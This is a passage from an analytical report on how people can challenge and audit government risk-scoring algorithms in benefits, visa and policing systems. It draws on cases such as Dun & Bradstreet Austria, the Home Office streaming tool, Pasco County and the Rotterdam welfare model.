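Hiding the score also prevents the reviewer from noticing when it is wrong. The Allegheny staff could recognise a faulty score only because they saw it alongside the family's history.

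Whether a reviewer should see the score depends on the reviewer's task. A caseworker establishing whether Ruth declared her son's wages does not need the score, which can only bias his reading of the payslips. An official deciding whether the score justifies a visit to her home needs to see it, along with the inputs that raised it. An agency can also ask officials to record their own view before seeing the score, so that any change of mind is visible. It could compare these designs in a field experiment, a method that *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) used in selective college admissions.

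### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. In his view, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. A legislature that would have refused an unreliable tool may approve it because an official has the last word, and if the tool harms someone, the agency can blame that official.

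Even if risk scores improve people's predictions, they can also change how much weight people give to risk compared with other aims. In an experiment, Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated government decisions with and without risk scores. In decisions about government loans, the scores made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

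The Allegheny studies are the best evidence against any blanket claim that human oversight fails, because they show experienced staff correcting a real tool's errors on the job. But those staff were correcting individual cases with the help of better records. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice that the agency has chosen the wrong target. Even if IRS examiners had handled every tax-credit audit perfectly, the agency would still have audited Black taxpayers far more often than others.

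Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval. A county could present results like Allegheny's as that evidence. The Home Office would have to show that its caseworkers reject incorrect recommendations, which a higher acceptance rate cannot show.

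## Notice, explanation and the power to challenge

People selected by an agency can often spot errors that a reviewer would miss. They know, for example, whether a payslip is theirs. But to challenge a ranking, they may need to know that the agency scored them and why their score was high, be able to correct the data behind it, and have someone independent review the result.

| | When the agency selects Ruth | When it orders her to repay |
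|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the score | Usually missing | Usually still missing |
| Knowing why | Usually missing | She learns why she owes money, but not why the agency checked her |
| Correcting the data | Possible, but she doesn't know which records matter | Possible, and the order names the missing wages |
| Review | Usually missing | She can appeal against the debt |

Notice matters most, because people can't ask for reasons or a review of a score they don't know exists. Big Brother Watch reports that the DWP begins its Targeted Case Reviews by demanding documents with minimal explanation. One man told the group that the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain", and that not knowing the reason for them made it worse.

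French law requires an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision, and to explain the algorithm's main rules if the person asks. The Senate added the duty to give notice, against the government's wishes, because it feared that the right to an explanation would be ineffective without it.

The French right of access to information about algorithms may have little effect in practice. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, describe an exercise in which researchers asked public and private bodies about 14 algorithms, from a metro turnstile to a tax-fraud model. They got six answers on the substance, five of which were refusals. The other came from the national employment agency, which released the source code of a program that sorts jobseekers' emails by priority. The team also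 searched for court cases about access to public source code between June 2022 and August 2024, and found two relevant judgments. The French duty to give notice also covers only individual administrative decisions, so an agency that regards selection as a preliminary step can argue that it doesn't have to give notice.

### Why courts rarely review selection

Courts usually review acts that change someone's legal position, and they often decline to review the choice of whom to check because they treat it as preparation. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), for example, the US Supreme Court held that an oil company had to wait for a regulator's final decision before challenging the start of proceedings against it, even though defending itself would cost the company money. The rule is sensible because without it, anyone with a lawyer could stall an investigation before it began.

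The rule works badly for rankings. By the time Ruth has a decision to appeal, the tribunal only needs to know whether her son's wages are missing, and her score has no bearing on that. Of the 150 people her agency selected, 90 had no serious overpayment, and once caseworkers clear them, they have no decision to appeal.

Courts also give officials wide discretion over whom to pursue. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants charged with crack cocaine offences said that prosecutors had singled them out because they were Black. They produced a list of 24 drug defendants, all Black, and asked for the government's records. The US Supreme Court held that they first had to show that the government had declined to prosecute similar suspects of other races. In *United States v. Bass* (2002), the Court repeated that defendants need some evidence of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory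 intent before they can obtain documents.

The list of 24 defendants was weak evidence because it showed only whom prosecutors had charged, not whom they had left alone. Only the government has good records of the people left alone, so a person who wants to challenge a ranking may need the agency's data to persuade a court to order the release of that same data. The researchers who measured the racial gap in US tax audits avoided this problem because their team included IRS and Treasury staff.

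Under *Armstrong*, a defendant who makes the required showing can still get the documents. The Court left open whether a defendant who has a prosecutor's admission of bias must also point to similar suspects. Several federal appeals courts have since required less evidence when the complaint is about police or federal agents rather than prosecutors. That lower standard could help people challenge rankings, because rankings mostly guide officers and caseworkers.

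### The barrier in deportation cases

Non-citizens face a higher barrier to challenging selective enforcement. Neuman (2000), in *Terrorism, Selective Deportation, and the First Amendment after Reno v. AADC*, recounts that an appeals court held in 1995 that the government could not single people out for deportation over political activity for which it could not punish a citizen. The US Supreme Court threw that case out in *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), holding that Congress had removed the courts' power to hear challenges to the decision to start deportation proceedings. It added that someone unlawfully in the country has no constitutional right to use selective enforcement as a defence against deportation.

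The restriction on the courts also affects people lawfully in the country. In *ABA Press Release on Reno v. ADC*, Anderson (1999), then president of the American Bar Association, complained that it applied even if officials deliberately targeted legal immigrants for their political views. Justice David Souter, dissenting, thought that closing off every remedy for a constitutional right would raise a serious constitutional question, according to EBSCO's *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee*.

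There are two main exceptions. The Court left open the possibility that, in a rare case, the basis for singling someone out could be so outrageous that a court would have to hear the claim. The restriction also covers only starting proceedings, deciding cases and carrying out removal orders. It does not cover detention, which is why the *Velesaca* plaintiffs could challenge ICE's refusal to release people. Someone ICE found through an address score could probably contest their detention, but would have great difficulty using the score as a defence against deportation.

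### What an explanation must contain

European law offers more help, at least once a score counts as an automated decision. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

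The Vienna court that referred the case had appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert thought she should also receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

The EU court, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could use either to contest the result. The agency can't refuse because its model is too complicated to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the outcome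 would have changed if their data had been different.

The court treated checking the data as a separate matter. People can see their personal data under the ordinary right of access, which applies even when there is no automated decision. The court applied that right to the credit profile itself, so in principle Ruth could ask for her score even if it led only to a letter. However, a national law may restrict the right, for instance to protect an investigation.

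### Two letters to Ruth

Suppose that Ruth's agency automatically suspends payments to everyone it selects, which makes it much more likely that the right to an explanation applies. The lowest selected score that month is 20%, and Ruth's is 24%. This letter would probably meet the standard:

> We have paused your benefit because a computer model selected your claim for a check. The model estimated a 24% chance that we have seriously overpaid you. This month we paused every claim with an estimate of 20% or more. Three things raised your estimate: your earnings change from month to month, your adult son lives with you, and your benefit is more than £900 a month. If any one of these had been different, your estimate would have been below 20% and we would not have paused your claim. We enclose the earnings, household and payment records we used. Please tell us if anything in them is wrong. You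 can also ask an official who has the power to restart your payments to look at your case.

The letter is accurate under the agency's model. Without her variable earnings or her large benefit, Ruth's score would have been about 14%, and without her son at home it would have been about 17%.

This one would fail:

> Our risk assessment tool selected your claim using a range of household and financial data, which it weights equally. We cannot provide further details because they could help people commit fraud.

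The agency could also fail by being too technical. It might tell Ruth that the logarithm of her odds is −2.94 + 0.69a + 0.41b + 0.69c, where each letter is 1 if a feature applies to her and 0 if it doesn't. The formula contains all the good letter's information about how the features affected her score, but most claimants wouldn't know how to use it.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret entitled it to say nothing more. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data if disclosure would reveal such a secret. The EU court held that a country cannot decide these cases in advance with a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

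A fraud department usually keeps information secret to protect its checks rather than a commercial advantage. The GDPR allows legislatures to limit the right of access for such reasons, but only through a law that is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of that right. An agency therefore needs more than a general statement that disclosure would be risky. The procedure the court set out for trade secrets would suit these disputes well.

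### What Article 86 adds

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and even after *SCHUFA* an agency can often say that a caseworker made the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that are not fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision if an agency based the decision on output from a listed high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

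The agency would therefore have to explain what part the flag played if a caseworker suspended Ruth's payments after the model flagged her, but probably not if he only asked her for payslips.

The European Commission has made it harder for agencies to argue that fraud models fall outside the high-risk category. Its *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, classifies a system that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk even if a human then assesses the claim, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. But the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU court can settle the question.

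According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 because the 2026 changes postponed them. Until then, an agency can argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Article 86 also does not apply where EU law already provides an equivalent right or where there is a lawful exception. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues for similar reasons that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. For rankings, the main value of Article 86 is that an agency could no longer avoid explaining a model's role merely by having an official sign the decision.

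### The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters

Agencies rarely spell out their case for secrecy. It seems to need five premises:

1. People planning fraud would find the disclosed details and understand them.
2. They could change the inputs that matter without anyone noticing.
3. The change would take them below the threshold and still leave the fraud worth committing.
4. No other check would catch them.
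5. The agency could not avoid the problem by disclosing less, or by disclosing in confidence.

The first premise is plausible for organised groups. Someone who files hundreds of false claims has good reason to study the system.

Amnesty International argues, in Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*, that people cannot change traits such as race or disability to cheat a model. That argument works well for ordinary claimants, but a gang using stolen or invented identities can put any age it likes on a form. The DWP's advances model was a response to that kind of mass online fraud, so the department's worry about cheating has some basis.

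The third premise is weak for many means-tested benefits. In the weights that the French family-benefits fund published in January 2026, higher income lowers the score and larger payments raise it. A household could lower its score by declaring more income, but it would then receive less money. Evasion would be easier if a model relied on something incidental, such as the time of day people apply, and an agency has a much better reason to withhold a detail like that.

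The fourth is doubtful when an agency has other sources of information. Someone who hides wages from a French benefits office has to get past automatic matching with employers' data as well as the score.

The fifth premise is too strong. An agency can say that a model exists, list the kinds of data it uses and publish its error rates by group without revealing the exact threshold, and it can show the rest to an auditor. Amsterdam published its model's inputs before its pilot had finished, and the French fund went further by releasing its code. These cases show that some agencies running fraud checks consider far more openness acceptable than the DWP does. They don't prove that full disclosure is harmless, because the French release is recent and Amsterdam never got beyond a pilot.

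### The disputes over the DWP's documents

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had asked the DWP to report every year on how its data analytics affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants. In its annual report of July 2024, the department said that a fairness analysis of the advances model raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". According to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the department withheld the analysis itself, saying that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates".

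In 2025 the DWP published referral and precision ratios by age and nationality. If that was safe, it is hard to see why publishing comparable figures in 2024 would have been dangerous. An earlier internal analysis had already found statistically significant differences between groups, but because it was kept secret, a parliamentary committee received only a one-line summary that gave no sign of them.

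Big Brother Watch found that the DWP had redacted even the names of coding languages, though a fraudster would gain almost nothing from learning that a model runs in Python. It also found that the department now withholds some information it once released, and says the DWP went to court to keep details of the advances model's data risks secret. In reply to such criticism, a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the department has appropriate safeguards and that staff make all decisions on entitlement and payment after looking at the available evidence.

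The Public Law Project has sent the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) a letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity, threatening legal action on eight possible grounds. One stated aim is to find out how the DWP uses the technology. In such a case, much of the work is establishing such facts before anyone can argue about the law.

### The UK visa-streaming tool

A group claim forced one ranking system out of use. The Home Office's streaming tool was an algorithm that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. It was supposed to decide only how much scrutiny an application received. An official who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior colleague. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

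Nationality was one of the inputs. The Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and anyone whose nationality was on it automatically received a red rating. British equality law allows ministers to authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities, and the department relied on such an authorisation.

A country could join the list because its nationals had many "adverse events", such as overstaying a visa or being refused one. At the average rates, 1,000 red applications would produce about 514 refusals, and 1,000 green ones about 5. Being on the list could therefore lead to refusals that kept a country there, even if its nationals' behaviour never changed.

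The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, filed a claim in June 2020 with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. It argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, that the loop made its results irrational, and that the Home Office had not carried out a required data protection assessment. It also argued that the ratings influenced decisions as well as scrutiny, which went beyond what ministers had authorised. In 2017 the government's immigration inspector had called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

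The gap in success rates is weaker evidence that the tool influenced decisions than it seems, because some red applications were presumably weaker anyway. The inspector's finding and the extra step for approving a red application are better evidence. The Home Office could have measured the tool's influence by hiding the ratings from officials for a random sample of applications.

The charity asked the High Court to ban the tool pending a substantive review of how it worked, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. The court never had to decide, because the government's lawyers said in a letter of 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would drop the tool and redesign the process by 30 October, leaving nationality out in the meantime. The department still denied that the tool was discriminatory.

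As a result, applicants got a change sooner than a judgment would have brought it, but no court ruled on whether the tool had been lawful. The Home Office remained free to defend a similar system later, and nobody established how many people had been wrongly refused.

### Pasco County's list of "prolific offenders"

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used a simple algorithm to list people it thought likely to commit crimes. Many were under 18. Deputies then repeatedly visited their homes and looked for reasons to fine their families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, told FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times.

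Jones and three other residents sued in March 2021, represented by the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. When it filed the case, the Institute for Justice (2021) noted that a former deputy had already told reporters that the orders were to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue". In one of the internal emails the firm obtained during the lawsuit, a deputy wrote that the goal was for people to "move away or go to prison".

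The residents' equal protection claim came closest to challenging the ranking itself. The judge dismissed it in March 2022 because people on the list were not a specially protected class and the law recognised no fundamental right "to be free from arrest", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The claims about what deputies had done at people's homes went ahead.

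The sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, and settled in December 2024, just before the trial. Wilson (2024), writing for the residents' lawyers in *Case Closed*, says that the sheriff admitted three kinds of constitutional violation. Deputies had gone beyond the ordinary freedom to knock on someone's door, interfered with family relationships, and interfered with residents' liberty without due process. The sheriff promised never to revive the programme, and the federal court can enforce that promise.

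An insurance fund run by the state sheriffs' association will pay the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. Despite its admissions, the office said in a statement that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", as quoted in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

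The residents won because deputies had used the list so aggressively and left so much evidence in emails and body-camera footage. If the sheriff had used the same scores only to plan ordinary patrols, the residents would probably have had no case under the claims that survived. It also helped that deputies had told one mother she was fined because of her son's place on the list. Most people an agency ranks never get such clear notice.

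### Who is best placed to challenge a ranking

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claim | Can win reasons or a reversal for the person affected | Slow, and one file reveals little about the whole ranking |
| Group claim | Can attack the system as a whole | The agency may withdraw the system before a court rules |
| Ombudsman | Can examine a pattern of cases at no cost to the people affected | Usually can only recommend |
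| Regulator | Can demand confidential documents and order changes | May have a narrow remit or decide not to act |

CK's case shows how slow an individual challenge can be. She won a final judgment in October 2019 that the credit agency owed her a better answer, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already done enough. More than five years after the judgment, the EU court sent the dispute back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract or a request for payslips.

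Group claims work better than individual ones for challenging rankings. JCWI did not have to prove that a particular applicant deserved a visa, and it could combine statistics, an official inspection and the Home Office's own letters. A charity can also bring a case on behalf of people who don't know that an agency has scored them. But it still needs money and a way to find out about the system.

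Ombudsmen and regulators can start with better information. The French rights ombudsman gave the Conseil d'État an opinion on the family-benefits model, though the court can ignore it. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act confirm that equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents about high-risk systems through AI regulators. But authorities may not use such powers. From 2021, campaigners in Pasco called on the US Justice Department to investigate the school district's relationship with the police. The department eventually reached a settlement with the district over its treatment of disabled students, but the settlement did not directly address the sheriff's programme, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

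The best arrangement is probably a regulator that can inspect every ranking in confidence, and a right for groups to sue if the regulator does nothing. Individual appeals would still be needed to correct wrong debts and penalties, but they are a poor way to find out whether a model is sound.

### Whether a right of appeal makes people trust AI

A right to challenge a decision might also make people more willing to accept AI in the benefits system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys in which researchers in Germany and France tested this with more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between waiting longer for a human official's decision, for instance eight weeks, and getting a faster decision from an AI system with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly refusing a claim.

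Many people would accept slightly more errors for a faster decision, but benefit recipients were markedly less willing than others. People who did not receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In the British survey, where about half the participants received Universal Credit, many participants preferred a human even if the AI was just as fast and accurate.

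The researchers told some participants that they could appeal the AI's decision to a human official. This raised trust only slightly and barely changed participants' overall view of the system. A plausible reason is that an appeal comes after the refusal, when a claimant has already lost income and has to find the time and evidence to contest it.

The surveys covered hypothetical decisions to award benefits and a hypothetical right of appeal. They did not measure how people feel about a score that leads only to a check, or whether actually winning an appeal would increase a person's trust in the system. Even so, they give officials reason to be wary of judging public acceptance by average opinion, because most of the people in that average will never depend on the decision.

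## What audits can establish

Checking whether a ranking is sound requires examining many cases together, and often the model too. An audit does this against stated criteria. The auditor may be a public body, a journalist or a campaign group, as long as they can report what they find.

### Five questions and the access they need

Officials sometimes say that a system has "passed an audit", which means little unless they also say what question the auditor asked. An audit can address at least five questions, and each needs different evidence.

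| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Is the system lawful? | Documents: the legal basis, the list of inputs, impact assessments |
| Is it accurate? | Outcomes of past checks and a random control sample |
| Is it even-handed? | The model (or its code) and data to run through it, plus outcomes for each group |
| Do staff follow the rules? | Case records, interviews and site visits |
| Does it achieve its aim? | Results for similar people or places without the system |

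A lawyer who has only the list of inputs can argue that a model uses a forbidden characteristic. An auditor who also has the model can show which groups get high scores, but needs data on outcomes to tell whether those scores are too high. A ranking can identify people at unusually high risk and still do no good, as the evaluation of Chicago's list suggested.

Outsiders rarely get most of this evidence. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, obtained some agencies' contracts for a fraud-scoring product. The contracts required tests of whether the product worked, but when the group asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary.

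### Inside Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city selected about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

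Journalists at Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to obtain Rotterdam's model. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), they had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and no other city disclosed as much. Rotterdam released the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts summarising each input. The journalists then discovered that the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis, arguing that the public interest justified doing so.

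The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, some about a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions such as "Is this person female?" Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model added up their results to give a score between 0 and 1.

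The journalists treated the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as the city had, and tested each input in two ways. They compared real groups, such as the men and women in the data. To isolate the effect of gender, they also scored two copies of the data, one with everyone marked as a man and the other with everyone marked as a woman.

The results for parents show why both tests matter. Parents' share of the high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the journalists marked everyone as the parent of one child, the proportion scoring above the threshold rose only from 10% to about 11%. Most of the gap came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship.

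Language had a much stronger effect of its own. With everything else unchanged, people marked as having poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people marked as fluent. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk, but this result is less certain. When the journalists repeated the plain comparison on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones, men were slightly more likely to be rated high-risk, although being marked as a woman still raised a person's score.

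The team also built profiles from interviews with people the city had investigated. They gave everyone in the data the same few traits and counted how many people crossed the threshold.

| Traits given to everyone | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| None (the real data) | 10% |
| Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch, sharing a home in a mainly migrant district | over 16% |
| Migrant mother, combining traits from the other two profiles | over 26% |
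| Mother aged 28 with money problems | over 28% |

The migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a single Dutch man with the opposite traits.

### What the Rotterdam tests left open

The journalists could not say how far these differences in scores reflected real differences in behaviour. Rotterdam had withheld the labels, which recorded whether each person had broken the rules, deliberately or not. It had also withheld the markers showing which people it had picked at random. With both, the team could have checked whether the model overestimated the risk for women or for people with poor Dutch, a test the city had the data to run itself.

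The evaluations the city did release provide more evidence about accuracy. In its random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, and the model was 50% better than random selection. That would mean about 32 of every 100 people the model selected had broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 selected at random. One expert who reviewed the results called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain is small for a system that examined 315 facts about each person.

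The training data may explain some of the weakness. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had pointed to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias, and it now considered the language measures an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. But its code included a script for comparing groups, which the city told Lighthouse Reports it had never run. It also declined to share details of a replacement model then in development.

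An audit can start without this much access. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that anyone who had studied the list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy could have spotted the biases before the city used the model. The paper relies on a list that a city official published in 2021. The language measures support its argument, since they are obviously linked to ethnic origin. But a list doesn't show how much each input matters. Whether someone is single, for example, looks important but barely affected the score. Reading the list is an easy way to decide what to test, and it can justify removing an input straight away.

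### Denmark without the code or the outcomes

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) pays Danish pensions, housing support and child benefits. A pension company, ATP, runs it and links personal data on millions of residents to look for fraud and error. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) cites reports that UDK was using about 60 models as of 2019. The models produce what staff call a "wonderlist" of people to investigate.

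Amnesty International's researchers described their two-year investigation in GIJN's *How We Did It*. They asked UDK for a joint audit with full access to the code and data. UDK gave them redacted design documents for some models and refused the rest, saying that the data were too sensitive and that details would help fraudsters. They then asked for data on the demographic make-up of the people the models had scored and on what had happened to them. UDK said that it did not hold the demographic data and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so no history exists.

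If that is correct, UDK could not have tested its models for unequal treatment either. Deleting old scores protects people's privacy, but an agency can first have a statistics office count the results by group and keep only the totals. The audit of the Dutch student-grant checks used official figures on origin in much the same way.

The design documents still included a chart of how strongly each input affected the results of one model, Really Single. This model predicts whether people who receive extra money for living alone actually live alone, and scores for unusual housing and residence patterns were among its strongest inputs. Amnesty International points out that such patterns are common among people who live with several generations of their family, as many migrants do. Another model, Model Abroad, scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

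The researchers also interviewed 34 people, including officials, academics and people affected by the system, and held two focus groups. One interviewee compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun". Such interviews are good evidence of how investigations affect people, but they cannot show whether a model or an ordinary tip-off led to a particular investigation.

Amnesty International's press release said that UDK "risks discriminating", while its article for GIJN states that Model Abroad discriminates on grounds such as national origin. The documents support the weaker claim for the system as a whole. For Model Abroad, a lawyer could make the stronger claim without statistics, because foreign ties are an input. UDK would then have to justify using them, perhaps by pointing out that some entitlements depend on where a person lives. Nobody outside UDK can say how many more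 migrants than other people it investigates, or how often it is wrong about them.

UDK denied the accusation of discrimination and said its practices had a legal basis, according to Hoosen (2024). It also rejected Amnesty International's suggestion that the system amounts to "social scoring", which the EU AI Act bans.

### How Los Angeles police used their list

Official auditors can usually demand documents and interview staff, so they are well placed to check whether an agency follows its own rules. In 2018 the civilian commission that oversees the Los Angeles police asked its inspector general to examine the force's data-driven programmes. A community group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, had requested the review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.

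One programme ranked people by points and was supposed to put the top 12 in each police area on a list of "chronic offenders". Under the 2017 rules, a person got 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each recent arrest for violence, 5 for each recent incident with a gun, and 1 for each "quality police contact". A gang member on parole with two recent arrests for violence and three such contacts would have 23 points. Officers might then send the person a letter, visit their home or check whether they were complying with parole.

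The inspector general's staff read the rules, visited eight of the 21 areas and analysed the programme's database. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found wide gaps between the design and the practice:

- Five of the eight areas chose people on informal recommendations from officers, and two did not use the points at all.
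- Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points.
- Among those with a detailed breakdown, 44% had one recorded arrest for violence or none, although the programme was meant for the most violent offenders.
- The written rules did not define a "quality" contact, or explain how to treat an arrest that never led to a conviction.

An auditor who tested only the points formula, however carefully, would not have learned that some officers ignored the ranking it produced.

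The review established less about fairness. The database did not record race, so staff looked it up for the 233 people then on active lists. About 31% were Black and 53% Latino, compared with 34% and 49% of people arrested for serious violent crimes. The lists and the arrests had similar racial makeups, but this doesn't show that either was fair, because both depend on where officers go and whom they stop.

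The inspector general could not establish whether the programme worked. For about half the entries in the database, including most arrests and stops, staff could not tell whether the programme had prompted the officers' actions. The main evidence in its favour was a report that homicides in the first area to use it fell from 36 to 16 in a year. The report came from the research firm that had helped design the programme and had received about $413,000 of the $900,000 spent on it.

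Data on the programme's other half, which sent patrols to areas with gun crime, were also flawed. Three of the patrol zones contained a police building, so the system counted cars parked there as police presence. Those parked cars accounted for up to a third of the hours of police presence recorded in 2018.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks government spending and performance for parliament. In 2021 it published a list of requirements for government algorithms, covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. The following year it applied them to nine systems. Only three met all the basic requirements, according to its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

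A pass meant that an organisation had suitable controls, not that the auditors had measured its system's error rate. The auditors asked each organisation to explain and document how it limited each risk, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. A system failed if it was rated high on any important point. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), shows that the three systems that passed were all simple. One matched number plates to addresses for traffic fines, another sent municipalities data for checking welfare claims, and the third helped to assess whether people were medically fit to drive.

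The reasons for failure also differed. Three organisations failed mainly because they could not show that only the right staff had access to the data and code. The agency responsible for identity documents could not tell how its outsourced software for judging passport photos worked, so it could not rule out that the software rejected some groups' photos more often. The police had not checked for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which forecast where crime would occur.

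Most of the organisations ran no checks for bias. The auditors therefore said they could not rule it out, which is a weaker claim than saying they had found it. A later audit of an algorithm for border checks had the same limit. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that the criticism was based on missing documents and that it had no reason to think unauthorised people could reach passenger data. That is a fair point about what the auditors proved, but the organisation is responsible for keeping the evidence, and without it nobody can confirm the government's reassurance either.

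The police objected to the audit's criteria. The auditors had marked them down for not carrying out the kind of privacy assessment the GDPR requires. The justice minister replied that a separate law governs police data and that the police had concluded they did not need an assessment under that law (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The Court of Audit answered its critics in general terms that its requirements came from existing laws and standards, and it called the reactions of the police and the migration department worrying. The minister's objection has some force on the legal question but does not address the criticism about bias. An earlier Tweede Kamer document shows that the minister had partly accepted that criticism and asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording such checks.

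### Assurance that the public cannot check

The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) closed its inquiry into the benefit-advances model on 6 August 2026 with the outcome "no further action". The Department for Work and Pensions had shown IMA staff classified material, so the IMA published only a "high-level reference" to the assurances it received.

Such an inquiry has some value because the IMA is separate from the DWP, began from complaints about discrimination, and saw material that campaigners had failed to obtain. If the model had used nationality directly, IMA staff would probably have found out. Agencies with a good reason for secrecy could never account for their models if confidential access had no value.

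The IMA was assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor, and concludes from this that EU citizens with protected rights are not at any increased risk of disadvantage. That doesn't follow, because other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, as the gap between UK and non-UK nationals in the DWP's own fairness assessment suggests. The IMA discussed that assessment with the department and may have seen separate figures for EU citizens that explain the gap. Its published summary contains no such figures, so a reader can't tell whether the IMA tested the point or accepted an explanation.

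The IMA also drew on the DWP's public record of the tool and on reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator. A list like this can make the support look broader than it is, because several bodies may rely on the same DWP documents, and one mistake in those documents could mislead them all. Their agreement is stronger evidence if at least one of them ran its own tests.

A better arrangement would be closer to the Dutch audit, in which the auditors saw the models in confidence but published their criteria, their method and a result for each system. This gave the police something specific to dispute. The IMA could similarly state which records its staff saw, whether they ran any tests, which groups they compared and how large the differences were, without disclosing any inputs or thresholds. Until it does, its assurance is reasonable evidence about the model's inputs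 but weak evidence about the model's effects.

### What happened after each audit

| Audit | What happened to the system |
|---|---|
| Rotterdam, 2023 | The city had already suspended it in 2021 |
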